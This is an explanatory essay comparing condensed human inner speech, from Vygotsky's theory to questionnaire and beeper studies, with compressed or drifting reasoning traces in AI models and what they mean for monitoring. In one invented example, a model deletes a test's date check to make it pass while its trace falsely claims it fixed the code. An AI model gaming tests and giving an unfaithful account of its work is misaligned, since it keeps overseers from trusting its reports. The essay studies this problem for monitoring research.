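# Condensed inner speech in people and compressed or drifting reasoning traces in AI models

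## What are inner speech and reasoning traces, and why compare them?

Inner speech is the silent speech people address to themselves. A reasoning trace is the text a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes before it gives its answer. Both can be written or spoken in full sentences, or condensed into a shorthand that an outsider struggles to follow.

Two invented examples show how inner speech and reasoning traces can range from full sentences to a few words. Someone packing for a trip might think, "The charger is still in the kitchen, and I will need it on the train, so I should fetch it before I close the bag." Or they might think only, "Kitchen. Then zip." A model fixing a program might write, "The test fails because the function returns the date as text, while the test expects a date object. I will convert the value before returning it and run the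 test again." Or it might write only, "date str, need obj. convert, rerun."

The two short versions leave out different things. "Kitchen" omits the charger, and only someone who had seen the half-packed bag could fill it in. The model's note drops most of the grammar but still includes the date, so a programmer with the code open could probably reconstruct the long version.

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky described people's condensed inner speech in 1934. In the 2020s, some models that developers had trained by reinforcement learning produced terse reasoning traces, and some much stranger ones. These traces matter because people check the behaviour of such models partly by reading what the models write before they answer.

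### Inner speech and private speech

Fernyhough and Borghi (2023), in *Inner speech as language process and cognitive tool*, define inner speech as silent speech directed to the self. They prefer the term to "inner monologue" and similar terms because it leaves open whether there is one voice or several. Private speech is the same self-directed talk said aloud, as when a four-year-old mutters "now the blue one" over a puzzle. It is common in young children, and Vygotsky and the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget called it egocentric speech. On Vygotsky's theory, talk with other people turns first into private speech and then into inner speech, losing words along the way. The process can also reverse, and adults who are stressed or stuck on something hard may start talking to themselves aloud again.

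Expanded inner speech has full sentences and the give-and-take of dialogue, while condensed inner speech is abbreviated. Fernyhough and Borghi treat them as the ends of a spectrum that a person can move along as a task gets easier or harder. Vygotsky called one kind of abbreviation predicativity, which means keeping what is said about a thing and leaving out the thing itself. For example, "This piece fits" becomes "Fits", and "The charger is in the kitchen" becomes "Kitchen". Inner speech also varies in how much it sounds like a voice, from a definite tone and accent to almost no sound. Written traces have no sound, so only the wording can be compared.

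People use speech to direct what others do as well as to inform them, and Fernyhough and Borghi argue that people can use it to direct themselves in the same way. This is their answer to the old puzzle of why people talk to themselves when they can hardly tell themselves anything new. Because the speaker is also the listener, very little needs explaining, which is one reason to expect inner speech to be abbreviated.

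### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Only the text and calculations that the model could redo from it carry over between steps. Comșa and Shanahan (2025) point out in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that a second model could therefore take over the history of a conversation and continue as if the earlier words had been its own.

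A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model generates by this same process before its answer. Software often separates the trace from the answer and may hide it. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) left several commercial models out of their study, *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, because the companies supplied only summaries of the traces.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail why writing things down helps a model. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, in which the calculation for each token passes upward through a fixed number of layers. Later tokens can draw on the intermediate results of earlier ones, but a result from a high layer can get back to a low layer only as a written token. A calculation with enough successive steps therefore has to pass through the text, which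 acts as working memory, though shorter calculations don't have to. Researchers use the term latent reasoning for computation that a model carries forward in its internal activations without writing it as text, and some have built experimental models that can do much more of it.

Humans may still be unable to read the working memory, because the tokens could in principle have meanings that no human knows. Korbak and colleagues expect traces to be readable by default because of how training begins.

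In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. This gives the model a strong tendency to use words as people do. Developers usually follow this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good responses. In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, a scoring rule grades them, and the training procedure makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. For a long time, developers based these grades on human preferences. In outcome-based reinforcement learning, they reward a correct final result regardless of the text that led to it.

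The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of this last stage. As DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described it, the company trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero by skipping supervised fine-tuning and going straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The reward had two parts of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between designated markers. For each question the model produced 16 responses, and the procedure compared each response's reward *r* with the average for the group:

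advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 responses have the right format and 4 have the right answer. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. Training makes the correct responses more probable and the wrong ones less probable. The advantage applies to the whole response, so a decisive step and a stray remark in the same correct response get the same credit.

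Developers sometimes alternate between these stages. For DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, the company first collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. It then alternated reinforcement learning with further fine-tuning.

Korbak and colleagues worry about the change in where the reward comes from. When people wrote or judged nearly all of the training data, readable text had an advantage. A reward based only on the right answer is the same whether or not the trace is easy to understand. A newly pretrained model's trace still starts out in ordinary language, as 1a3orn (2025) notes in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*. It sometimes stops resembling any human language, but only after long training.

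### Four departures from plain prose

The word "strange" covers too many kinds of reasoning trace. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy on the forum LessWrong, groups compressed sentences, mixtures of human languages, invented languages and jargon under "linguistic drift". *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) uses "illegible" for nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters. Broad labels are convenient for a first survey, but they make it hard to ask about causes, because a pressure that produces one of these features may not affect the others. The invented note about the date, rewritten four ways, shows how different they are.

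| Departure | The invented note, rewritten | What a reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | "date str, need obj. convert, rerun." | The code, and a programmer's abbreviations |
| Semantic drift | "The date is still weather. I will garden it before returning it and run the test again." | The private senses of "weather" and "garden" |
| Language mixing | "The test fails because la función devuelve la fecha como texto. I will convert it and run the test again." | Spanish |
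| Degenerate text | "The test fails date date date returning returning the the" | Perhaps nothing would help |

Compression means saying the same thing in fewer tokens. A trace that is short because it leaves the reasoning out is not compressed. Roytburg and colleagues give the example of a trace that consists of "the answer is 5", which contains no reasoning to compress. Using fewer letters also doesn't always mean using fewer tokens. A common long word may be a single token, while an odd abbreviation of it may split into two or three, so a note that looks clipped to a person may save very few tokens.

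In semantic drift, words take on senses that differ from ordinary usage. The drifted note in the table is grammatical, and its second sentence is as long as the one it replaces, so counting tokens would not reveal the drift. It is easy to spot only because "garden" makes no sense in that position. If a model had come to use "check" to mean "delete", a reader could find every sentence clear and get the meaning wrong without noticing.

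Language mixing is switching between human languages within one trace. It is the easiest to undo because the foreign words keep their usual meanings and can be translated. Degenerate text consists of loops, repeated words or random strings that appear to have no meaning, though this is not yet settled. 1a3orn suggests that empty repetition might help a model break out of an unproductive line of reasoning, or might be an accident that training preserved because it happened to occur in successful responses.

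The boundaries between these kinds of departure aren't always clear. 1a3orn conjectures that, over training, a few words used in slightly private senses could multiply until they amount to a new language, or two alternating languages could merge into a creole. One trace can also show several departures at once, so a single score for strangeness won't show which one made it hard to read.

### Legibility, faithfulness and monitorability

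People may be able to read a trace without being able to rely on it. Legibility is how well a human or another model can follow a trace. Faithfulness is how accurately the trace reflects the process that produced the answer. A monitor is a person or model that reads traces or actions to detect unwanted behaviour, and monitorability is how well a monitor can predict some behaviour of interest from the trace. When an automated monitor flags something, developers can block the response, substitute a safer action or look more closely.

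Suppose a developer tells a model to make a failing date test pass. Instead of repairing the program, the model deletes the line of the test that checks the date. Its trace reads: "The function returned the date as text. I will convert the value so that the test passes." The trace is legible, since anyone can follow it, but it is not faithful, because the model never converted the value. A monitor that sees only the trace would expect the model to repair the program.

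If the trace instead read "conv hard. rm date chk, test green," it would be less legible, but it would reflect what happened. A monitor who deciphered it would know about the deleted date check.

A reasoning trace can also be monitorable without being faithful. For example, the model might write that it will remove the check because the check is obsolete, when the real reason is that two attempts at a conversion failed. The stated reason is false, but the trace still alerts the monitor before the check is removed.

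Comșa and Shanahan asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe how it had done so. The description included reading the poem aloud several times, which the model could not do. The model gave this description after writing the poem, so it is not a reasoning trace. It still shows how readily a model can produce a false but plausible human story about its own workings.

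The three properties also differ in how measurable they are. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that nobody can measure faithfulness directly, because that would require fully interpreting the model's internal computation. Monitorability is more concrete but depends on who or what does the monitoring. They propose two proxies that are easier to measure, each scored from 0 to 4. Legibility is whether a human can follow the text, and coverage is whether the text contains all the steps a person would need to reach the same answer.

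On their scale, a trace written wholly in a different language from the question scores 0 for legibility, though it can still score 4 for coverage. They reason that the first person to check a trace will probably be the person who asked the question. That seems fair for a human user, but an automated monitor that handles both languages might process the same trace without difficulty.

Roytburg and colleagues complain that researchers use "legibility" to mean different things. Some ask human readers to judge it, some use an AI judge to look for meaningless text, and some test whether a weak model can catch a stronger one's bad answers. Roytburg and colleagues instead give a weaker model the start of a trace and record whether it can reach the correct answer from there. A trace in smooth English that skips a crucial step could do well with a human reader but badly on this test. Two studies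 of "legibility" may therefore measure different properties.

### The two questions

Comșa and Shanahan remark that the hidden monologues of recent models are reminiscent of what people report when they reflect on their own thoughts. Developers can store and search a trace, whereas nobody can observe another person's inner speech. Still, the resemblance suggests a possible shared explanation. Developers often want shorter traces, and some add a length penalty, which lowers the reward for responses that are long or miss a token budget. Does this pressure to be brief make traces unreadable, as it supposedly abbreviates inner speech?

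The unreadable part may instead come from elsewhere in training. Korbak and colleagues list two separate dangers: more outcome-based training might let traces drift from legible English, and a length penalty might lead a model to skip important steps.

The second question is what a monitor can still learn from a trace that is hard to read, and the answer depends partly on the first question. If traces are hard to read because they are brief, developers could allow more tokens or train monitors to expand the shorthand. If words are changing meaning for some other reason, allowing more tokens would not restore the old meanings, and a monitor that was good at expanding abbreviations could still misread the words.

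## Why does inner speech become abbreviated, according to Vygotsky?

In *Thinking and Speech* (1934), Vygotsky argued that inner speech becomes abbreviated because the speaker is also the listener. People who talk to themselves already know what they are talking about, so they can leave out everything except what they have to say about it. In the same chapter (chapter 7), he also argued that self-directed speech changes in both grammar and meaning before it becomes silent.

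Vygotsky was arguing partly against the American behaviourist John B. Watson. *Inner Speech* (Alderson-Day and Fernyhough, 2015) describes Watson's view that self-directed talk fades to a whisper and then to silent thought. Watson put the abbreviation down to habit, since people take short cuts in anything they have practised enough. Vygotsky agreed with him that a recording of someone's inner speech would make no sense to anyone else, but thought that words drop out because the listener doesn't need them.

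### From conversation to silent speech

Suppose a father is helping his daughter with a jigsaw and says, "Turn the blue piece round." Later, while doing a puzzle of her own near other children, she says the same sentence aloud, now to direct herself. According to Vygotsky, private speech and social speech are hardly distinguishable at the age of three.

Over the next few years, the girl's private speech changes to suit its purpose. She starts saying just "Round", because she is looking at the puzzle piece and has no reason to name it. By seven, a child's private speech differs from social speech in nearly every feature, and a listener who can't see the puzzle will struggle to follow it.

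Sound disappears last, because the speaker gains nothing from hearing a phrase she already knows. Vygotsky adds that speech changed this much no longer fits the structure of speech aloud. Eventually she thinks "Round" without saying it.

According to Vygotsky, the use of speech changes first, then its grammar, and only then its sound. This order is his main disagreement with Watson, who saw inner speech as ordinary speech that had become quieter until it was silent. On Watson's view, the sound would go first and the grammar could stay the same.

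### Does private speech die out or go inward?

Piaget studied private speech before Vygotsky did. In his early work, he held that young children think egocentrically, meaning they don't adapt their thinking to other people's points of view, and that private speech is this thinking spoken aloud. He thought it accompanied what the child was doing without helping, and disappeared as the child learned to take account of others.

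New Learning Online's *Piaget on the Language and Thought of the Child*, an extract from Piaget's book, describes a child who comments aloud on almost everything they do, with remarks like "I'm drawing a hat". An adult in the same passage argues silently with an imagined opponent, which makes what the adult later says aloud easier for others to understand. So Piaget thought that self-directed speech becomes more like talk with other people as people grow up, while Vygotsky thought it becomes less like it.

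They agreed that children talk aloud to themselves less as they approach school age. Vygotsky compared this to a child who stops counting on their fingers. That child still counts in their head, and a child who stops muttering may likewise still be talking silently.

Vygotsky thought two of his findings were hard for Piaget's account to explain. Children talked to themselves more when they ran into a difficulty, which would be odd if the talk did nothing for them. Private speech also became harder to understand as it became rarer. Vygotsky reported that its distinctive features rose from almost nothing at three to nearly 100% at seven, though the chapter doesn't explain how he scored them. If private speech came from a failure to adapt to others, it should have sounded most like ordinary conversation in the oldest children.

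Vygotsky tested Piaget's account with experiments that took away the child's sense of having an audience. Piaget had noticed that children talk to themselves mainly in the company of other children, that they assume the others understand, and that they speak at normal volume. Vygotsky removed each of these features in turn and compared the rate of private speech with the same child's rate in an ordinary setting. If Piaget was right, children should have talked to themselves more once they were free of the need to make themselves understood. They should have done so less if private speech had not yet fully separated from its origins in social speech.

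In the first series of experiments, Vygotsky placed each child among children who were deaf or spoke a different language, so that nobody nearby seemed to understand. The rate of private speech fell to zero in most cases, and to an average of one eighth of its previous level in the rest.

In the second series, he took away the child's familiar company by putting the child with strangers, at a corner table away from the others, or completely alone, with the experimenter leaving halfway through. The rate was six times as high in the ordinary setting as in these conditions.

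The third series of experiments made it hard or impossible to speak at normal volume. Some children sat far from the others in a large hall, some had their voices drowned out by an orchestra or other loud noise, and some were told to speak quietly or in a soundless whisper. The ordinary rate of egocentric speech was 5.4 times the rate under these conditions.

All three results go against the prediction that Vygotsky drew from Piaget's theory, but it is hard to say how strong they are because the chapter doesn't report how many children took part, their ages in these experiments, or separate figures for each arrangement. In the book's preface, Vygotsky says that he generally preferred theoretical discussion to detailed analysis of data.

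Some of the arrangements might also have quietened children for other reasons. Strangers make many children shy, and an instruction to whisper discourages all talk. An orchestra loud enough to drown out a child's voice presumably made it harder for the observer to hear too. The first series is less open to these objections, because the child still had playmates and could speak freely, and it produced the largest fall. But it shows only that private speech depends on an apparent audience. It can't show that the speech later turns silent, since a child who has stopped talking might be talking inwardly or not using words at all.

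In *Comments on Vygotsky's critical remarks*, Piaget (1962) wrote of his sadness at discovering Vygotsky's work 25 years after its publication, when Vygotsky had died. By then his own theories had changed, and in a note to Vygotsky's *Thinking and Speaking*, another English version of the work, an editor warns that the criticism hardly applies to Piaget's later theories. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough say that adults go on using private speech to control and motivate themselves, so both men seem to have been wrong that it stops at school age.

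### Leaving out what the listener already knows

Vygotsky found that as children's private speech got shorter, they kept the predicate and the words that went with it and dropped the subject, rather than dropping words at random or simply shortening sentences as in a telegram. This is called predicativity, though Vygotsky didn't mean the subject and predicate of school grammar.

Vygotsky called what is already in mind the psychological subject of a sentence, and what the speaker adds the psychological predicate. In his example, "The clock fell," either part can be the predicate. If someone notices that a clock has stopped and asks why, the clock is already on their mind and the news is that it fell, so a short answer would be "It fell." If they hear a crash from the next room and ask what fell, the falling is already on their mind and the news is that it was the clock, so a short answer would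 be "The clock." Predicativity means keeping whichever part is new.

People also abbreviate in conversation when the circumstances allow it. Nobody who is offered tea replies, "No, I do not want a glass of tea." In Vygotsky's best-known example, several people are waiting for the "B" tram. When it appears, one of them says "It's coming" or just "B", rather than "The 'B' tram that we have been waiting for is coming." The short version is enough because everyone there is thinking about the same thing.

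Vygotsky also took an example from Tolstoy's *Anna Karenina*. Levin, who has proposed to Kitty once and been refused, writes in chalk the first letter of each word in a question: W, Y, A, M, I, C, B, D, T, M, N, O, T. Kitty works out that they stand for "When you answered me, 'It cannot be,' did that mean never or then?" She replies with I, C, N, A, O, T, for "I could not answer otherwise then." Tolstoy had declared his love to his future wife the same way.

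The initials preserve every word of the sentence, including "I" and "you", and leave out most of the letters, so the scene is not really an example of predicativity. As at the tram stop, abbreviation is possible because speaker and listener already have the same subject in mind. Even so, at one point Levin cannot fill in what Kitty has written and has to read the answer in her eyes.

Full sentences don't help much when this condition is missing. Vygotsky quotes a comic verse in which two deaf men appear before a deaf judge. One complains about a stolen cow, the other replies about his father's meadow, and the judge gives a verdict about a girl.

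In inner speech, the speaker and the listener are the same person, so the listener always knows the subject already. Vygotsky therefore concluded that inner speech is entirely predicative, meaning that it omits the subject and keeps only what is said about it. He wrote that the subject stays in the mind without words, like the number a pupil carries while doing addition.

The sounds of words shrink for the same reason. Vygotsky cites a 1905 study in which Lemaître found twelve-year-olds who thought of the sentence "Les montagnes de la Suisse sont belles" ("The mountains of Switzerland are beautiful") as a row of initial letters with the vague outline of some hills behind it. Vygotsky adds that inner speech does not always reduce words to their initials.

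Vygotsky's evidence doesn't justify the word "entirely." He observed children's private speech becoming more predicative and assumed that the trend continued after the speech became silent and he could no longer observe it. His argument from shared knowledge doesn't justify the word either, because it shows that people talking to themselves can always drop the subject, not that they always do. Researchers have since tried to measure how condensed inner speech is, with mixed results.

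### Why writing is the opposite case

Someone who writes to a friend about the tram can't just put "B". The friend is not at the stop, may not know the writer was waiting for anything, and will read the letter later, so the writer has to spell out the situation in words.

Writers also can't use tone of voice, and Vygotsky used a story of Dostoevsky's to show how much meaning tone can convey. In it, six drunken workmen hold an entire argument using one unprintable noun. One says it with contempt, another doubtfully, a third as an insult, and so on until they all understand each other perfectly. A transcript would show only the same word repeated six times, so a reader couldn't tell what each man meant.

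Vygotsky considered writing the fullest form of speech and inner speech the most abbreviated. Conversation falls in between, because people talking to each other have only some of their knowledge in common. He also thought that people often use inner speech as a mental rough draft of what they are about to write. To turn this draft into a letter, they have to put back the grammatical subjects they left out and rebuild the sentences for a reader who doesn't share their thoughts.

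### How words take on private meanings

Leaving words out doesn't have to change what the remaining words mean, but Vygotsky thought that the meanings of words also change in inner speech. He explained this change with a distinction borrowed from the French psychologist Paulhan. A word's meaning is what stays the same from one context to the next, like its dictionary definition. Its sense is everything it brings to mind for a particular person in a particular context.

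A Russian version of the fable of the grasshopper and the ant ends with the word "dance". The word keeps its dictionary meaning, but in the story its sense is both "be merry" and "die". Vygotsky argued that this contextual sense predominates in inner speech, whereas people in conversation rely mainly on the dictionary meaning. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough give the example of "interview", which names an appointment but, to the person thinking it, might also include worry, hope and the need to prepare.

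Vygotsky claimed that words also fuse together in inner speech. He compared this process, called agglutination, with the way some languages build long words out of short ones. The Delaware language, for instance, combines "obtain", "boat" and "us" into a single word. He reported that children produce more such compounds as their private speech gets closer to inner speech, although he didn't quote any.

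A word can also take on the sense of its whole context. The title of Gogol's *Dead Souls* refers at first to dead serfs who are still on the official lists, so their owners can buy and sell them. By the end it also refers to the main characters, who are alive but spiritually dead. A reader needs the whole book to understand the two words of the title, and Vygotsky thought a single word of inner speech could hold as much sense.

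An eavesdropper would find these private senses harder to understand than missing subjects. Anyone who could see the jigsaw could work out what "Round" referred to. But if the girl had come to use "round" for the whole annoying experience of a piece that looks right and won't go in, the eavesdropper would also need to know something of her history with puzzles. Vygotsky compared this to the private dialects that develop among people who live together, like the brothers in Tolstoy's *Childhood, Adolescence, and Youth*.

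Vygotsky claims that the words of inner speech are always idiomatic and that nobody can translate them into ordinary language. This seems too strong, since he also says that translating such a word takes a great many ordinary words, which is difficult but not impossible. His evidence is weaker here than for predicativity. He says that his experiments with children revealed these changes of meaning, but nearly all his examples come from literature.

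### Thought that is not yet in words

Vygotsky regarded inner speech as speech, however condensed it becomes. He believed that thought lies behind it and does not come in words. He gave the example of seeing a barefoot boy in a blue shirt run down the street. The onlooker takes in the boy, the shirt, its colour, the running and the bare feet all at once. To tell someone about it, they have to divide it into words and put the words in order. Vygotsky compared a thought to a cloud that releases a shower of words.

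Vygotsky argued that thoughts and sentences can't be the same thing, because they don't match one to one. "The clock fell" might express the thought "It's not my fault that the clock is broken," but the speaker could also express that thought by saying they had only been dusting. He drew on the director Konstantin Stanislavski, who taught actors to look for the unspoken thought behind each line. For example, a character who says that believers are blessed may be thinking, "Let's stop this conversation."

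Vygotsky believed that putting a thought into words is part of finishing it. He gave the example of a character in a story by Uspensky who wanders about in torment because he can't find the words for what he is thinking. In Vygotsky's view, the man has begun a thought but not finished it.

Vygotsky believed that motive, meaning a person's needs, interests and emotions, lies behind thought. He compared thought to a cloud and motive to the wind that moves it. The full path runs from motive to thought, inner speech, the meanings of ordinary words, and finally the words themselves. People may stop at any point along it, or go back. If he was right, even a perfect transcript of someone's inner speech would be an incomplete record of their thinking.

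### Fernyhough's four levels

Vygotsky was mainly interested in how external speech becomes inner speech. *Alien voices and inner dialogue* (Fernyhough, 2004) developed his account into a four-level model in which inner speech can also become external again. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. External dialogue | Child and adult talk to each other | "Does it go here?" "No, turn it round." |
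| 2. Private speech | The child holds both sides of the conversation aloud, and later under her breath | "Does it go here? No, turn it round." |
| 3. Expanded inner speech | She has the same exchange silently, still with the give-and-take of conversation | The same words, unspoken |
| 4. Condensed inner speech | Little of ordinary language is left | "Round", or less |

Separating level 3 from level 4 allows for people who talk silently to themselves in full sentences, a possibility Vygotsky ruled out by claiming that inner speech is always predicative. Fernyhough says that inner speech at level 4 is still an exchange between different points of view. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough add that these are all present at once instead of taking turns.

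In this model, people's inner speech is condensed by default and expands when they are under stress or face a difficult task. Someone putting up a shelf might think just "Bracket" until the bracket won't fit, then "Hang on, is this the left one or the right one?" If the difficulty continues, they may say it aloud.

In the 2004 paper, Fernyhough suggested that people might hear voices when their condensed inner speech expands under stress and they mistake the resulting dialogue for someone else's.

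The claim that inner speech expands when a task is hard does not follow directly from Vygotsky's explanation, because people talking to themselves know what they are talking about whether the task is easy or hard. Perhaps people who are stuck are no longer sure what they are dealing with, and have to spell it out. The person with the shelf needs to say which bracket because they have begun to doubt which one it is.

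Vygotsky's observations support only part of the claim that difficulty makes people talk to themselves aloud and in fuller sentences. He found that children talked aloud to themselves more when a task became difficult. But he also reported that the private speech they used to work through problems was more predicative than their other private speech, meaning that it more often dropped the subject and kept the predicate. Their sentences were therefore shorter when the thinking was harder.

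The two claims could both be true, because Vygotsky was comparing different uses of speech in developing children, while Fernyhough's model describes how one person's speech changes as a task gets harder. To test the model, a researcher would need to make a task harder for the same person and check both whether their sentences become fuller and whether they start talking aloud.

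## How condensed is people's inner speech when it is measured?

Studies of adults mostly suggest that inner speech is less condensed than Vygotsky claimed, but the results conflict, and nearly all of them depend on people's own reports of their inner speech. Children's private speech should be easier to study because it is audible, but most research on it concerns when children talk to themselves and whether it helps them. Few studies examine the grammar of what they say.

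### Do children drop more subjects as they get older?

If Vygotsky was right about predicativity, then between the ages of about three and seven, children should say "Fits" more often and "This piece fits" less often in their private speech. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report that private speech shows some of the changes he expected, including abbreviation. They cite Goudena (1992) but give no figures.

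The timing of private speech is better documented. Kohlberg, Yaeger and Hjertholm (1968) found that it peaks at around age five. *How not to decide whether inner speech is speech* (Gregory, 2022) reports figures from Winsler and Naglieri (2003), who gave a problem-solving task to participants aged 5 to 17. Whispering and muttering rose from 13.4% among five-year-olds to 28.2% among nine-year-olds, then became less common. Children's self-directed speech therefore seems to get quieter before it becomes silent. Vygotsky and Watson both expected this, and the figures can't distinguish between their accounts because they don't cover grammar.

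McGonigle-Chalmers, Slater and Smith (2014) gave three- and four-year-olds a new sorting task, sometimes with another person in the room. The children commented aloud on the task more when they had company, while incomplete or mumbled remarks were about equally common either way. Perhaps children speak in full when someone might be listening and shorten what they say when they are talking only to themselves. But the researchers counted incomplete and mumbled remarks together, and a mumbled sentence can be grammatically complete.

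Even an accurate count of missing subjects would need a comparison. A girl may also say "Fits" to her father when they are both looking at the puzzle, as people at Vygotsky's tram stop say "It's coming." To show that private speech is special, a researcher would have to find that she drops more subjects when talking to herself than to someone who can see what she is doing.

### What adults say on questionnaires

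McCarthy-Jones and Fernyhough (2011) wrote the Varieties of Inner Speech Questionnaire to test some of Vygotsky's ideas on adults. It has 18 statements, and people rate how well each applies to them on a six-point scale. One of them is about thinking "using brief phrases and single words rather than full sentences." Alderson-Day and Fernyhough give these results, which come from university students:

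| Feature of inner speech | Responses indicating at least some experience of it |
|---|---|
| Judging or motivating oneself | 82.5% |
| Back-and-forth dialogue | 77.2% |
| Condensed wording | 36.1% |
| Other people's voices | 25.8% |

A later student sample gave very similar figures. Condensed wording was less than half as common as dialogue. This fits poorly with Vygotsky's claim that inner speech is entirely predicative and with Fernyhough's view that it is condensed by default, although Fernyhough could reply that people hardly notice their most condensed inner speech.

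The 36.1% doesn't measure how much of people's inner speech is condensed, because someone who thinks in fragments once a day and someone who does it all the time could both agree with the statement.

Hardy, Hall and Hardy (2005) got very different results when they asked athletes to estimate percentages directly. The athletes classed 23% of their self-talk as single words and 59% as phrases, leaving about 18% for full sentences. The question covered talking aloud as well as silently, and athletes have good reason to be brief. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough mention a study that trained tennis players to give themselves instructions like "shoulder, low." How much people abbreviate may depend on what they are doing.

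In *Toward a Phenomenology of Inner Speaking*, Hurlburt, Heavey and Kelsey (2013) doubt that any ordinary questionnaire can describe inner speech accurately. People learn what "blue" means because others can point to blue things, but nobody can point to a brief phrase in someone else's head. Two people may therefore use the same words for different experiences. They also argue that most people don't know some basic facts about their own experience until they have practised describing it.

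### Interrupting people at random

Russell Hurlburt's alternative is Descriptive Experience Sampling. Participants carry a beeper that goes off at random about six times a day. They note what they were experiencing just before each beep, and go through their notes with interviewers within 24 hours. They usually repeat this over several days, because on the first day many can't say whether they were talking to themselves or just thinking.

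The main figures come from a 2008 study by Heavey and Hurlburt. They gave 407 students a questionnaire about psychological symptoms, divided them into ten groups by score, and picked three at random from each group. They collected about ten samples from each of these 30 students and found inner speech in 26% of the samples. The rate for individual students ranged from 0% to 75%, and five students had none.

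Klinger and Cox had earlier used a beeper to sample college students' thoughts and found inner monologue in about three quarters of samples. Hurlburt and colleagues think this figure is far too high. Klinger and Cox asked students to report their thoughts back to the earliest one they could remember well, so a student could report a sentence from some time before the beep. The students also had no practice in telling words apart from other kinds of thought.

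When Hurlburt's participants did talk to themselves, they generally used complete sentences, such as "I don't want to go" or "My pinky toe is ugly." Hurlburt and colleagues conclude that condensation is relatively uncommon. They also say that people who condense leave out the predicate at least as often as the subject. Their example is Angela, who noticed a new restaurant while driving and thought, "Thai food!" On their reading, she named the subject and left out the predicate, that she was happy to find it.

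This example is weaker than it looks, because Vygotsky counted whatever is new as the predicate. Angela was already looking at the restaurant, and the new information was what it served, so "Thai food!" is a predicate in his sense.

Some of the other reports fit his theory less well. People occasionally described a gap in an inner sentence, as in "I'd like a ___ with cream cheese", where the rhythm left room for "bagel" but the word was missing, even though it is the word a listener would most need. Others had the sense of speaking without any words.

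Hurlburt and colleagues report a percentage for how often people talk to themselves, but they don't say how many inner utterances were full sentences and how many were fragments. They say that their participants don't represent any large population, and apart from the 2008 results, they give impressions of how common things are, such as "not frequently, we think."

The same sampling suggests that people often think without words. Hurlburt calls this unsymbolized thinking, and the 2008 study found it in about 22% of samples. For example, one participant, Abigail, was wondering whether her friend Julio would pick her up in his car or his truck. She was sure what she was wondering, but had no words or pictures in mind.

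Hurlburt would say that Abigail wasn't using inner speech. A follower of Vygotsky might call the same moment inner speech at its most condensed, since Vygotsky wrote that inner speech approaches thinking in pure meanings. Condensation is common if wordless thoughts count as condensed inner speech, and fairly rare otherwise. An interview can't settle whether they should count, because both sides agree that there were no words to report.

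### Why people's reports are weak evidence about grammar

A researcher needs the exact words to tell whether someone dropped the subject of a sentence, but people often remember what they meant better than how they put it. Someone who thought "Fits" and someone who thought "This piece fits" would remember much the same thing a minute later.

If Vygotsky was right that people abbreviate when the listener already knows the subject, interviews will also make inner speech look fuller than it was. An interviewer can't see which puzzle piece the participant was holding, for example, so the participant has to name it to be understood. Hurlburt's interviewers try to get the original words, and people do report fragments like "Thai food!", so the reports may preserve some of the condensation. But nobody has a recording to check them against.

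Alderson-Day and Fernyhough are also concerned that the several rounds of detailed interviews in Hurlburt's method may change the experiences people report. A participant who has learned that unsymbolized thinking exists may start to find it. Hurlburt thinks untrained reports are the distorted ones, because people who assume all thought is in words will describe wordless thoughts as talking to themselves.

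### What laboratory tasks can measure

Some researchers rely less on people's reports and look for the effects of inner speech on behaviour. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough describe an experiment in which Filik and Barber (2011) tracked people's eyes as they silently read limericks. Some limericks rhymed in a northern English accent but not a southern one, and others rhymed in a southern accent but not a northern one. Readers' eye movements were disrupted when the rhyme failed in their own accent, which suggests that their inner speech kept that accent.

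Oppenheim and Dell (2008) had people recite tongue-twisters aloud or silently and report their slips. In both cases the slips tended to be real words, but people confused similar sounds, such as those in "reef" and "leaf", only when they spoke aloud. This suggested that inner speech keeps the words but loses some of the sound. Oppenheim and Dell (2010) later found these confusions when people silently mouthed the words, so inner speech may have more sound when people move their lips. However, Corley, Brocklehurst and Moat (2011) also found them in silent speech.

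These experiments can show how much sound there is in inner speech, but not whether people leave out the subjects of their sentences, because the experimenter supplies the words.

Laboratory tasks also give some support to Fernyhough's claim that inner speech expands when a task is hard. Alexander and Nygaard (2008) played people a conversation between a fast talker and a slow one, then gave them passages that the two had supposedly written. When the passages were difficult, people silently read the slow talker's passages more slowly. When the passages were easy, only people with strong mental imagery did so. Difficulty apparently made most readers' inner voice more noticeable.

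Emerson and Miyake (2003) found no such effect of difficulty. They had people switch between arithmetic rules while keeping their speech muscles busy with something else, which disrupts inner speech. The disruption slowed switching, but no more for harder tasks than for easier ones. Its effect depended on whether the task reminded people which rule to use. In a follow-up, the disruption slowed switching when the reminder was a single letter, such as "S", but not when it was a whole word, such as "SHAPE". People seem to have used inner speech to expand the abbreviation.

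Neither result shows whether people's own silent sentences get longer as a task gets harder, which is the part of Fernyhough's claim that concerns grammar.

### Where "4,000 words a minute" comes from

Korba (1990), in *The Rate of Inner Speech*, put the speed of inner speech at the equivalent of more than 4,000 words a minute, or about 67 words a second. His participants solved verbal problems silently while he recorded the activity of their speech muscles. They then reported the clipped inner speech they had used, and expanded it into a full statement of how they had solved the problem. The high figure depends on counting the words in the full statement:

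equivalent rate = words in the expanded statement / minutes spent on the problem

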